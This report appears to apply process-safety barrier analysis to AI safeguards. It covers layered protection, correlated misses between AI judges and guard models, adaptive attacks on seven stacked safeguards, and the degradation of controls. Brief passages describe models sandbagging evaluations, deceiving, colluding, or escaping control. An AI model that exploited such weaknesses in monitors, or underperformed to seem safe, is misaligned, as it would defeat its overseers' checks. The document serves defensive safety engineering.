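Red-teaming fails the test in both diagrams because it doesn't itself keep users from getting the outputs that testers got. Only a repair or a decision not to release the model would do that. In the 2025 diagram, the stated purpose of red-teaming is to detect anomalous behaviour.

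Interpretability tools have the same limitation. Gipiškis and colleagues write elsewhere in their catalogue that these tools can help detect whether an answer came from a process inside the model that represents deception. That could be very valuable, because an honest model and a skilfully deceptive one may behave alike. But if researchers discover deception and the model keeps running with the same permissions, it hasn't been restrained. A tool that automatically suspended the model whenever it detected deception would be a different entry, with all three steps.

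The 2024 diagram also treats two controls as reactive that can be preventive. Customer checks normally take place before someone gets access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, compares them to the checks gene synthesis companies should make that a customer is a legitimate scientist. It adds that developers need to verify over time that a customer's requests match the stated purpose, and this monitoring could belong on the reactive side. Output censoring is also preventive if it stops the text before the user sees it. With these corrections, the left-hand side has three possible barriers instead of two, even though red-teaming has moved off it. Misclassifying controls can therefore understate a company's prevention as well as overstate it.

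A more basic problem with human-in-the-loop oversight is that the 2025 diagram places it among the barriers that act after people have lost effective control of the agent, when a person may no longer be able to refuse anything. An international shutdown protocol makes more sense there, since cutting electricity or computing doesn't require the agent's cooperation. The protocol would still need someone to detect the loss of control and several governments to agree on a response before the harm was complete.

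Koessler and Schuett avoided this confusion in their 2023 sketch by putting the automated detection of copies on the right. The detection still needs a response, but its position makes clear that it does not prevent the copying.

These examples were illustrations in papers that also covered many other methods, and neither team was designing a working safety system. The mistakes matter mainly because other people may copy them. Gipiškis and colleagues wrote their catalogue for people who draft technical standards, and placed the text in the public domain so that anyone could paste it into a standard. The same problem occurs outside AI. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) lists an intrusion detection system as a preventive barrier, although an alarm about an intruder doesn't keep a spillway gate shut unless somebody or something responds.

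Bowtie specialists correct such entries by deleting or combining them. In a worked example for an overfilling tank, Wolters Kluwer (2022) removed "Periodic inspection of the overflow system" because it couldn't prevent the overfill on its own and had no related barrier on the same line. The guide groups related entries into one family, partly according to which of them detects, decides and acts. An AI company could do this with red-teaming by naming the person who receives the findings and the action that must follow.

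### What a dangerous-capability test can stop

Many frontier safety frameworks depend on tests for dangerous abilities, which are only the detection step of a barrier. Gipiškis and colleagues suggest that "to prevent AI systems from self-proliferating", developers can evaluate whether the systems are able to copy themselves to other computers. Developers learn about the danger from the evaluation, but a model that completes every step of the test is just as able to copy itself afterwards. Their catalogue also recommends running the test in a secure environment, and this environment, rather than the test, keeps the model from spreading during the test.

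To complete the barrier, the company needs a threshold that defines which results are too dangerous and a binding halt or restriction that keeps the model from doing harm. Without both, it has only a measurement, even if it intends to act on the result.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assigns an action to each of three zones. Models in the green zone can be deployed routinely with continuous monitoring. The framework calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment in the yellow zone, and for suspending development, deployment or both in the red zone. The laboratory placed all the recent models it tested in the green or yellow zones, so the tests didn't show whether a developer would act on a red-zone result.

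OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also connects its thresholds to action. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development as well. The framework therefore includes all three steps, but the leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves a good deal of discretion in the second step.

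OpenAI had to apply these rules in August 2026, when it reported that Astra's preliminary test results were too strong to rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. In response, OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, moved testing into isolated environments and strengthened the protection of the weights, without waiting for proof that Astra had reached that level. Some Astra training and testing met the new standard, but a significant number of other tasks stayed on hold until OpenAI had moved them to safer systems.

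Both the tests and the Hugging Face incident contributed to the slowdown. OpenAI cited the incident as a reason for its two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), staff had said earlier in the week of the Astra announcement that the company was slowing down testing while it improved security. The case is good evidence that OpenAI can halt work on a dangerous model, but weaker evidence that a test result would have been enough without an incident that had just embarrassed the company.

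Timing affects evaluations differently from alarms. If the danger begins when the public gets access, a company can hold the model back until testing is done. But if the danger comes from the company's own use of the model, it may already be present before testers report their results. A pre-release test can't prevent a theft or sabotage attempt during training, however strict the threshold for release.

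The detection step can fail too. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that a model may underperform during an evaluation so that testers classify it as safe, or that a developer may arrange for this to happen. They compare this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A binding rule gives no protection if the evaluation never produces the result that should trigger it.

Companies can also change their commitments to act. Anthropic, for example, made some of its promises to delay depend on its competitors. An analyst should therefore check what the current rule is, who can waive it, and whether it has ever stopped the company from doing something it wanted to do.

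### What detection is good for

The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index were right that detection is not prevention, but that doesn't make it a poor use of money. Manheim and Homewood help explain what detection can and can't do by separating "control", which works before or during an AI system's operation, from "oversight", which reviews what has happened or sets policy. Control in this sense requires the ability to start, restrict or stop an action.

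They classify red-teaming as oversight, even when it happens before release. It can contribute to prevention only by leading to a control, such as a repair. They say the same of anomaly detection, where a person receives an alert and then intervenes. The barrier method agrees on the main point, though it uses different terms and divides the categories slightly differently.

The classification also depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. In Manheim and Homewood's example, a factory line makes products automatically and a person rejects the faulty ones. The inspector provides oversight after the product is finished if the system is the machinery alone, but if the system includes the inspector, the rejection is a control that acts before the product leaves. Similarly, an output filter acts after the model has finished its answer but before the user receives it, so it can be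 classified as detection or prevention depending on whether the system includes the filter.

Detecting harm after the event sometimes makes it possible to repair it. A bank that discovers a fraudulent payment in time may be able to reverse it. Some harms involving AI can also be repaired, for example by changing a stolen password or restoring a deleted file. The knowledge in a dangerous answer is much harder to take back, so the same monitoring system might mitigate one kind of misuse well and another hardly at all.

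Manheim and Homewood see three benefits in detecting a failure even when nobody can undo it. Managers who know that failures will be detected have a reason to reduce the risk beforehand. The company can keep the same failure from happening again, and other companies can learn from it. Users may also behave better if they expect someone to notice, although this won't deter a person who needs only one answer and doesn't mind losing the account.

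These benefits require people to look for failures and report them honestly. Manheim and Homewood warn that companies have reasons to hide failures or not look very hard for them, and suggest that outside audits may be necessary. They think after-the-fact oversight is not enough to prevent a loss of control over AI, because there may be no chance to correct the first serious failure.

When a failure is less final, good detection can be more useful than another barrier. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of dangerous requests, and a review of past conversations helps engineers reduce this to 2%. A second, independent filter that misses half of what reaches it would only reduce the original 10% to 5%. The review doesn't stop any requests by itself, so a bowtie diagram would show it as a degradation control, but here it prevents more harm than the second filter would.

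## How dependence between controls reduces their joint protection

The second filter in that example halves the number of missed requests only because it is independent of the classifier. If it tended to miss the same requests, it might catch hardly any of those the classifier missed. Claims about "defence in depth" usually assume that safeguards fail independently, but until recently almost nobody had measured whether AI safeguards do. Studies from 2025 and 2026 now provide some measurements.

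### When engineers can multiply

Process engineers often estimate how frequently an accident will happen with layers of protection analysis (LOPA). They start with the frequency of the initiating event, such as an oversized petrol delivery, and multiply it by the probability of failure on demand of each layer that should stop it. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, gives the formula for a single initiating event, which in words is:

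frequency of the top event = frequency of the initiating event × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is one layer's probability of failure on demand. The petrol tank's 0.003 overfills a year from oversized deliveries came from this calculation.

Extra safety layers add less protection when they tend to fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail on the same occasions, all ten fail together one time in ten, so nine of them add no protection.

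Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) requires the layers to be independent of each other and of the event they guard against. Suppose an intruder steals an administrator's password at an AI company once a year, and the company has a monitor that catches 99% of intruders. Multiplying one theft a year by the monitor's 1% miss rate gives one undetected intrusion a century. But if the stolen password also lets the intruder switch off the monitor, there could be one a year.

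When layers depend on each other, Jahanian recommends fault tree analysis, which works backwards from the top event to the basic failures that could cause it. If two layers share a part, the tree shows how its failure affects both.

### A shared cause limits what extra layers can do

A common-cause failure is one cause that defeats two or more barriers together, like the stuck gauge that silenced three alarms at Buncefield. Let c be the probability that such a cause is present when two layers are needed, and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that each layer fails for its own reasons when it is absent. The probability that both fail is then:

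P = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

Suppose each of two layers fails 1% of the time for its own reasons, and a common cause defeats both 0.1% of the time. The table compares this case with some alternatives.

| Design | Probability that every layer fails | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, no common cause | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two layers, common cause of 0.001 | 0.0011 | 1 in 900 |
| Three layers, same common cause | 0.0010 | 1 in 1,000 |
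| Two layers, common cause halved to 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 1 in 1,700 |

A rare common cause of failure makes the two layers eleven times as likely to fail together. Adding a third layer that is as good as the others but exposed to the same cause lowers the failure probability by only 9%. Without the common cause, the third layer would lower it by 99%. Halving the probability of the common cause reduces the risk far more than adding the third layer, but doesn't increase the number of safeguards.

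Testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal this dependence. Each would fail about 1.1% of the time, and an engineer who multiplied the two rates would predict a joint failure rate of 0.00012, about nine times too low. The standard measure of this dependence is the beta factor, which Yang (2026) describes in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* as the conditional probability that a common cause disables the other channels too. In this example it is 0.001 ÷ 0.011, or about 9%.

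AI safeguards can share a login system, a store of logs or a configuration setting. In the case of Anthropic's contractors, one setting disabled both the biology classifiers and their logs. A shared service was also involved in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

### Hard cases create correlation without a shared part

Two layers that share no parts can still fail together, because some cases are harder for both of them. Suppose half of all dangerous requests are easy to recognise and half are hard. Each layer misses 2% of the easy ones and 38% of the hard ones, which is 20% overall. If the layers' misses were independent across all dangerous requests, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of dangerous requests would get past both. If the misses are independent only within the easy group and within the hard group, about 7.2% get past both.

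Suppose two layers each miss 2% of easy requests and 38% of hard ones, and the two kinds of request are equally common. Each layer misses 20% of requests overall, so if the layers were independent, both would miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%. The true figure is higher, even if the layers are independent within each group. Both miss 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the easy requests and 0.38 × 0.38 = 14.44% of the hard ones, for an average of 7.24%, nearly twice the prediction. A request that has got past one layer is probably hard, so the next layer is more likely than usual to miss it.

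Eckhardt and Lee described this effect in 1985 for computer programs written separately to the same specification. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to AI systems that write software and AI systems that check it. For two safeguards, the same formula is:

joint miss rate = (A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. In the example it is 0.0324, which accounts for the difference between 4% and 7.24%.

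Researchers often report this dependence as a correlation coefficient, φ (phi), which is 1 if two layers miss exactly the same cases and 0 if their misses are unrelated. Even a φ of about 0.2, as in the example, almost doubles the number of requests that get past both layers compared with unrelated misses.

A third layer of the same kind would lower the joint miss rate from 7.2% to 2.7%. Three independent layers would reach 0.8%, but the third layer still helps much more here than it did against a common cause. The right remedy therefore depends on why the layers fail together. Engineers can add layers to deal with hard cases, but to deal with a common cause they have to remove or protect its source.

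The mix of requests also affects both the joint miss rate and φ, the correlation between the layers' misses. If attackers send only hard requests, 14.4% get past both layers, yet φ falls to zero because the requests are all equally hard and the layers' misses among them are unrelated. A low correlation therefore does not prove that protection is good, and a correlation measured on everyday traffic may not hold for attackers.

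Two layers with opposite weaknesses can miss fewer requests together than two independent layers would. Suppose requests are split evenly between two kinds, and A misses 2% of the first kind and 38% of the second, while B does the reverse. Each misses 20% overall. If their misses are independent within each kind, together they miss 0.02 × 0.38 = 0.76% of requests, compared with 4% for fully independent layers. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that deliberately different methods could achieve this in principle.

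### Twenty-seven programmers and 48 AI-written programs

The best-known test of independence is John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 experiment. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among their answers. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities, who did not communicate, each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They then ran the programs on a million random test cases. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

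*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Five agent systems, using 23 models and three programming languages, produced 69 programs. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 preliminary tests, and 48 did. In the million test cases that followed, at least two programs failed on 429 cases, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

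Differences between the programs gave less protection than one might expect. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in the geometry, which switching programming languages doesn't correct. The specification asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which means finding the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead found the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger.

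Voting still reduced failures, from 387 in a million for the average program to 131 for the average group of three voting by majority. But much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Voting couldn't correct the shared mistake when two of the three programs made it, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

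### Language models choose the same wrong answers

Developers often use one language model to check another, so it matters whether different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. If each model picked at random among three wrong options, the two would agree a third of the time. The models agreed substantially more often than that, and two closely related ones chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

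Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, with the same basic architecture or of similar size. It was also higher between more accurate models. Better models may therefore not solve the problem, because two of them may each make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of the mistakes that remain.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can limit the benefit of combining models. When models answered a question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it.

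A set of safeguards usually works by veto instead of majority vote, so one model that detects the danger can be enough, even if the others miss it. But if any of 15 models could block a request, users would also face false alarms from all 15.

### Rules and AI judges

Yang's October 2026 study tests safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. It uses 1,119 example actions, such as commands that delete files or expose passwords, with 560 of them labeled as actions to block. One safeguard is a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text of an action. The other four are "judges", language models that read the action and give a verdict, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

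The fixed rules alone missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and two of the judges each missed 10.5%. Combining one of these judges with the rules gave a very different result from combining the two judges.

| Pair | Predicted joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The second judge halved the misses, from 10.5% to 5.2%, but it would have cut them by about 90% if the two judges' misses had been independent. The median correlation (φ) was 0.43 between two judges and 0.01 between the rules and a judge, if sending an action to a human reviewer doesn't count as stopping it.

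Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(typical miss rate of one layer)

The typical rate is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two judges in the table, this gives ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers. Under the stricter counting rule, pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules combined with one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together were worth fewer than two layers.

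Using judges from different companies did little to reduce the overlap in what they missed. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and its misses overlapped with the American judges' misses about as much as the American judges' misses overlapped with each other.

A safeguard's own accuracy was also a poor guide to how much protection it added. Extra rules for cloud computing reduced the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under the stricter count, but added no joint protection because they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, but caught two or three that each group of three judges had let through. Adding the full rule set to three judges caught 17 to 28 more actions, depending on the group, while adding a fourth judge caught 0 to 13 more.

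Some safeguards can refer an action for human review instead of blocking it, so their miss rate depends on whether a referral counts as a success. The OpenAI judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate across all 560 was 1.4% if referrals count as successes and 9.8% if they don't. The lower figure is right only if a person responds in time, which the study couldn't test because it had no human reviewers.

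The encouraging result for rules calls for caution. Yang also developed the rule system, all three main collections of actions came from the same project, and the team had added rules after seeing some of the cases. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in the collection they weren't designed for, so a nearly independent layer can still let many through. On another team's set of commands, where every layer missed most of the dangerous ones, the rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

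Yang's formal test did not establish that the rules and judges were independent. The study found no clear correlation between them, which is a weaker result. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the safeguards, so the study measures protection against a fixed set of examples. An attacker who knew the rules could look for actions that both kinds of safeguard miss.

### Seven safeguards around one model

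*Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026) used an adaptive attacker to test seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, on 100 harmful requests. The safeguards included filters on the request text, probes that read the model's internal activity, and a separate guard model that classified requests and answers.

In the version of the study that Yang cites, failures were positively correlated in all 15 pairs that the team could measure, with φ between 0.30 and 0.75. The joint failure rate was up to 17 percentage points higher than the product of the individual failure rates. Most of the correlation disappeared once the team compared requests of similar difficulty. The safeguards apparently failed together mainly because the model complied with some requests more readily than others. Similarities in how the safeguards worked seem to have contributed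 little, if anything.

A revised version supports a more cautious reading. An earlier version had used the same sequence of random numbers for attacks on different safeguards, which could make two attacks almost identical. The team therefore ran new, separate attacks three times. They also attacked the model with no safeguards to measure how much two attacks would agree anyway, and found a φ of 0.62.

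The 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model had φ values between 0.49 and 0.65, so none clearly exceeded this baseline. Difficulty explained 71% or 83% of their average correlation, depending on how it was calculated. On Llama-2-7b-chat, a model that refuses more readily, difficulty explained only 34%. The safeguards were still far from independent, but the experiment couldn't show that any pair shared a weakness specific to those two.

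Safeguards were sometimes highly correlated because they blocked nothing. In one test, two of the safeguards blocked none of 800 attack prompts, so they had a correlation of 1 with each other and with having no safeguard at all. Safeguards that block nothing will always fail together, even if different companies made them. It therefore makes sense to check that each layer stops something before asking whether two layers are independent.

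The team then attacked all the safeguards together. The prediction in the table is the share of requests on which every safeguard had failed when tested separately. Unlike multiplying the separate failure rates, this accounts for safeguards failing on the same requests.

| System | Predicted success of attacks | Measured success of attacks | Success against its best single safeguard | Harmless requests refused |
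|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% | 83% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% | 82% |

Attacks on the unprotected model succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model provided nearly all the protection, and adding the other six safeguards to it had no measurable benefit. Without the guard model, the six safeguards together worked better than the best one alone, but the improvement was less than half of what was expected.

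The assembled system also refused 83% of harmless requests, although combining the separate results for its seven safeguards had predicted 60%. The refusals included 23 requests out of 100 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Two of the safeguards change the prompt before the model answers, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. Interaction differs from correlation because it changes what the safeguards do when they operate together, so testing them separately can't reveal it.

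Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat are old and weak by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The comparison between testing safeguards separately and testing them together is more likely to apply, since any company can combine safeguards that affect one another.

### Alignment techniques that fail under the same conditions

Dung and Mai look at dependence at an earlier stage, when developers try to give a model safe behaviour in the first place. They compare seven alignment techniques:

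- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another AI's judgements, based on written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation has a less capable supervisor train a more capable model.
- AI debate has two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and adjusts patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty.
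- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains the world and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person divide a difficult task among weaker AIs, then uses the combined result to train a stronger one.

The table checks each technique against seven failure modes, or conditions under which it has a non-negligible chance of failing, and "Yes" means that the technique is prone to that failure. One failure mode is a high "safety tax", which means that the technique is so expensive, or reduces performance so much, that developers are unwilling to use it. Another is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, for example on insecure code, leads to bad behaviour in many other areas.

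| Technique | High safety tax | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Checking as hard as doing | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
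| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | Yes |

Dung and Mai's table lists iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both, so these entries appear as "Unclear" here.

The three techniques at the top are the cheapest to use, and the conditions that threaten them overlap almost completely. Every condition that threatens RLHF also threatens RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation. A developer who used all three would still have no technique that was safe from early deception, for example. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap largely to all three relying on the standard way of building models, in which a model first learns from a huge amount of text and developers then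 adjust its behaviour.

Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because dangerous generalisation is the only failure condition that clearly affects both. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. No failure condition clearly affects both Scientist AI and representation engineering, but Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have little reason to choose it.

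The table's entries are two researchers' judgements, which they call exploratory, and no experiment supports most of them. The table also doesn't weight conditions by likelihood, which may vary widely, so a technique with two serious weaknesses could be worse than one with five remote ones. If two techniques have "Yes" in the same column, the same condition threatens both, but they wouldn't necessarily fail on the same occasion.

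Most of these techniques are not separate barriers. RLHF and RLAIF both shape the behaviour of one model, so they help form a single barrier, the model's own refusal. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other controls outside the model, which are more likely to provide another barrier.

### What a dependency table would contain

An AI company could show these dependencies in a table in its safety framework. Jahanian uses a similar one for fires in road tunnels, where the functions include putting out the fire, extracting the smoke and evacuating people. Each row is a subsystem, each column is a function, and a 1 means that the function needs that subsystem. If a row has several 1s, the failure of that subsystem would disable several functions. If two functions each need one subsystem of their own and one in common, the calculation reduces to the common-cause formula above.

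AI safeguards need extra categories of dependence because they can share things other than equipment. Ghanem lists six: training data, the model they were derived from, the training procedure and vendor, the surrounding tools and prompts, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Two safeguards from different vendors may still have learned from the same public text. If both apply the same written definition of a dangerous request, both will let through anything the definition leaves out.

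The table below shows how an invented company might fill this in for one path, on which a user asks for dangerous help.

| | Refusal training | Output classifier | Monitoring with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descends from | Model A | Model A | Model B |
| Main training examples | Set 1 | Sets 1 and 2 | Set 2 |
| Definition of danger | Policy X | Policy X | Policy X |
| Services it needs | Model servers | Model servers, request router | Request router, log store, account system |
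| Setting that disables it | None | Trusted-customer switch | Trusted-customer switch |
| Who must respond | Nobody | Nobody | Reviewer on duty |
| Misses out of 10,000 dangerous requests | 500 | 400 | 1,000 |

The rows show where one cause could defeat two barriers. If the request router failed and let traffic through unchecked, the classifier and the monitoring would both stop working. The trusted-customer switch would also disable both, so using it by mistake would leave only the refusal training. A gap in Policy X could affect all three barriers.

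The last row needs joint results, obtained by running every barrier on the same requests. Suppose refusal training misses 500 of 10,000 requests and the classifier misses 400. If their misses were independent, they would both miss 500 × 400 ÷ 10,000 = 20 requests. If they actually both miss 90, that is 4.5 times as many as independence predicts, and a risk estimate should use the measured rate of 90 in 10,000 instead of multiplying the separate rates.

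The company would need both the list of shared parts and the joint test, because each can reveal problems that the other misses. Ten thousand test requests sent while the router is working wouldn't show what happens when it fails. A complete list of services and training data wouldn't show which requests are hard for both a classifier and a model. The list might also raise false alarms, since two barriers can share a vendor but rarely fail together.

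Joint results need a description of the test that says where the requests came from, whether anyone adapted them to the safeguards, and whether sending a request to a human counted as stopping it. The company should also test the assembled system, since Alotaibi and colleagues found that results from testing safeguards separately can be too optimistic even after allowing for overlap. They recommend using correlations to choose safeguards, then measuring how well the complete system works.

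The table should also include model versions. Yang asked for one version of an Anthropic judge and later found that another had answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a record of which model had handled each call. Ghanem recommends measuring dependence again whenever a model changes, because updating one safeguard can alter its overlap with all the others.

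A human reviewer who reads an AI's verdict before forming an opinion may repeat the AI's mistake. Two reviewers who both start from the same AI summary are therefore less independent, even if they sign off separately. Ghanem suggests having reviewers record their own judgement first. The table could also include what the reviewer on duty sees before deciding.

Very low joint failure rates are hard to demonstrate by testing. If a company tries 560 dangerous requests and none gets past two barriers, the true joint failure rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of 0.01% would take about 30,000 requests without a joint failure, and the requests would have to resemble those that real attackers send. Multiplying the results of two small tests takes far fewer requests, which helps explain why people do it. A company that has only the small tests can still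 publish the multiplied rate, provided it labels independence as an assumption and also gives the higher failure rate that is still consistent with the joint data.

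## How barrier degradation is tracked

A failure rate describes a barrier as it was when someone measured it. The petrol tank's high-level trip may fail only 1% of the time in good order, but if a technician disconnects its sensor, it will fail every time until someone reconnects it. CCPS and EI therefore separate a barrier's inherent strength (how well it works as designed) from its condition (its state at a particular moment). They compare strength to the number of holes in a slice of Swiss cheese and condition to the size of the holes, which grow as the barrier degrades.

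How often a barrier fails depends on both its error rate while running and how often it is off. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of dangerous requests while running, and a faulty setting leaves it off 3% of the time. If requests arrive evenly, it misses 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05 = 7.85% of them overall. A company that tests only the running classifier will report a 5% miss rate, even though more than a third of the actual misses happen while it is off.

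### Standards and checks in the oil industry

Tracking degradation starts with a performance standard, because nobody can tell whether a barrier has degraded without knowing what it should do. Hauge and Øien (2016), in *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry*, give examples from offshore platforms. A gas detector has to respond within 4 seconds, and an emergency shutdown valve has to close within 30 seconds. If the system that protects a pipeline from excess pressure fails, an operator in the control room has to close the inlet valve within 2 minutes. Engineers can check the detector and the valve with a functional test, and the operator's response with an exercise.

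A single test can't settle requirements about reliability. One of their examples allows a group of 40 shutdown valves no more than one dangerous failure a year, so engineers need a year of records from all 40. The reverse also holds. A valve with an excellent record may have jammed since its last test, and the record won't show it. Hauge and Øien therefore recommend different checks at different intervals:

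| Check | Suggested frequency |
|---|---|
| Watch the status of barriers and log every override | Continuously |
| Review overdue maintenance and reported failures | Weekly or monthly |
| Compare the year's failures with the required performance | Yearly |
| Carry out audits and management reviews | Every two or three years |

The tank's trip has degradation factors besides wear. According to CCPS and EI, staff may never have realised that the site needed a trip, may have left it out of the maintenance plan, or may have put it back into service incorrectly after maintenance. The matching degradation controls are a proper study of the hazards, an inspection programme, and competent staff with a written procedure for checking the trip.

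### Five colours

CCPS and EI colour each barrier in the bowtie to show its condition, using a scheme from a major oil and gas company. The last two columns of the table below add examples.

| Colour | Condition | Tank's high-level trip | AI classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | In place, available and effective | Passed its latest test on time | Blocks the required share of test requests on every route to the model |
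| Yellow | Working below its intended level | Closes the valve, but too slowly | Misses more test requests than the standard allows |
| Red | Not in place or not available | Valve has jammed | Has crashed, and requests pass unchecked |
| White | No current information | Test is overdue | Nobody has tested it since the last model update |
| Black | Turned off or deactivated | Disconnected for maintenance | Disabled for a group of users |

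Black is an optional subdivision of red. It helps because a jammed valve needs to be repaired, while a disconnected one needs to be reconnected. White keeps people from assuming that a barrier works when they lack information about it. A barrier with an overdue test may work perfectly, but a manager who sees three white barriers in a row knows that the path may be unprotected.

Some companies use plus, zero and minus signs instead of colours. CCPS and EI point out that these signs also stand for a barrier's designed strength, so a reader could mistake a strong barrier for one in good condition.

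### What a live dashboard can hide

Several Norwegian platforms show the condition of their barriers on a screen. On Goliat, a floating production vessel, the software marks each piece of safety equipment green, yellow or red based on fault alarms, overrides, unfinished repairs and late tests. It then has to combine these colours into one for the whole barrier. The simplest rule is to give the barrier the colour of its worst part, which avoids the problem described earlier, where a barrier with a useless valve still scores 67%.

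CCPS and EI warn that a "real time" dashboard only shows each barrier's status at the last update, which may be months or years old. Some measurements, such as the thickness of a corroding wall or the flow from a fire pump, are hard to take continuously. The dashboard's colours also hide how close a barrier is to the next category, and people may rely on the dashboard and stop examining the barriers themselves.

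Adding up the colours can mislead too. If a crew repairs ten faulty signs on an escape route and then the main shutdown valve fails, the number of red items drops from ten to one, although the platform is probably in more danger. Hauge and Øien give a similar warning and suggest showing a risk estimate alongside the count. They admit that fully modelling how each failure changes the risk would be very hard, partly because human activity is difficult to model.

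### Five questions for a review meeting

CCPS and EI want people from operations, maintenance and engineering to meet regularly and ask five questions about the bowtie:

1. Have the threats changed, or the demands on the barriers?
2. What condition are the barriers in now, and is any of them unavailable or switched off?
3. Is it safe to continue, or should the operation stop?
4. Do the barriers need strengthening at once, or does the site need temporary extra barriers in order to continue?
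5. In what order will the site restore its barriers to their designed condition?

A single meeting is too short to examine every barrier closely, so the team discusses all the serious known problems each time and reviews the barriers in detail by turns, covering them all over, say, 12 months. CCPS and EI stress that updating the diagram doesn't reduce the risk. The risk falls only when someone repairs a barrier, adds one or stops the operation.

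Hauge and Øien say that when a barrier fails between meetings, staff should report it and look for a way to compensate, such as reducing production or replacing a part immediately. If they can't compensate, they should assess the risk and continue operating only if they can justify doing so. JPT's *Advanced Process Safety Barrier Management by Applying Proactive Incident Investigation* goes further and recommends investigating each failed barrier as an incident, even when no accident followed. Without these investigations, a company learns why its barriers fail only after several have failed together.

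### How long a failure stays hidden

The tank's trip does nothing on an ordinary day, so nobody notices if it breaks. Engineers estimate the effect of such hidden failures with a simple approximation:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

Suppose the trip breaks at a rate of 0.02 failures a month and the site tests it every six months. The chance that it breaks during one interval is about 0.02 × 6 = 0.12. A break comes on average halfway through the interval, so the average probability that the trip is out of action is 0.12 ÷ 2 = 0.06. Monthly testing alone cuts this to 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, a sixfold reduction.

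The approximation assumes that each test finds every fault and that repair is immediate. If the monthly test can find only 80% of faults, and a thorough yearly inspection finds the rest, the average becomes 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.02 × 12 ÷ 2 = 0.032. The faults the monthly test can't find account for three-quarters of the total.

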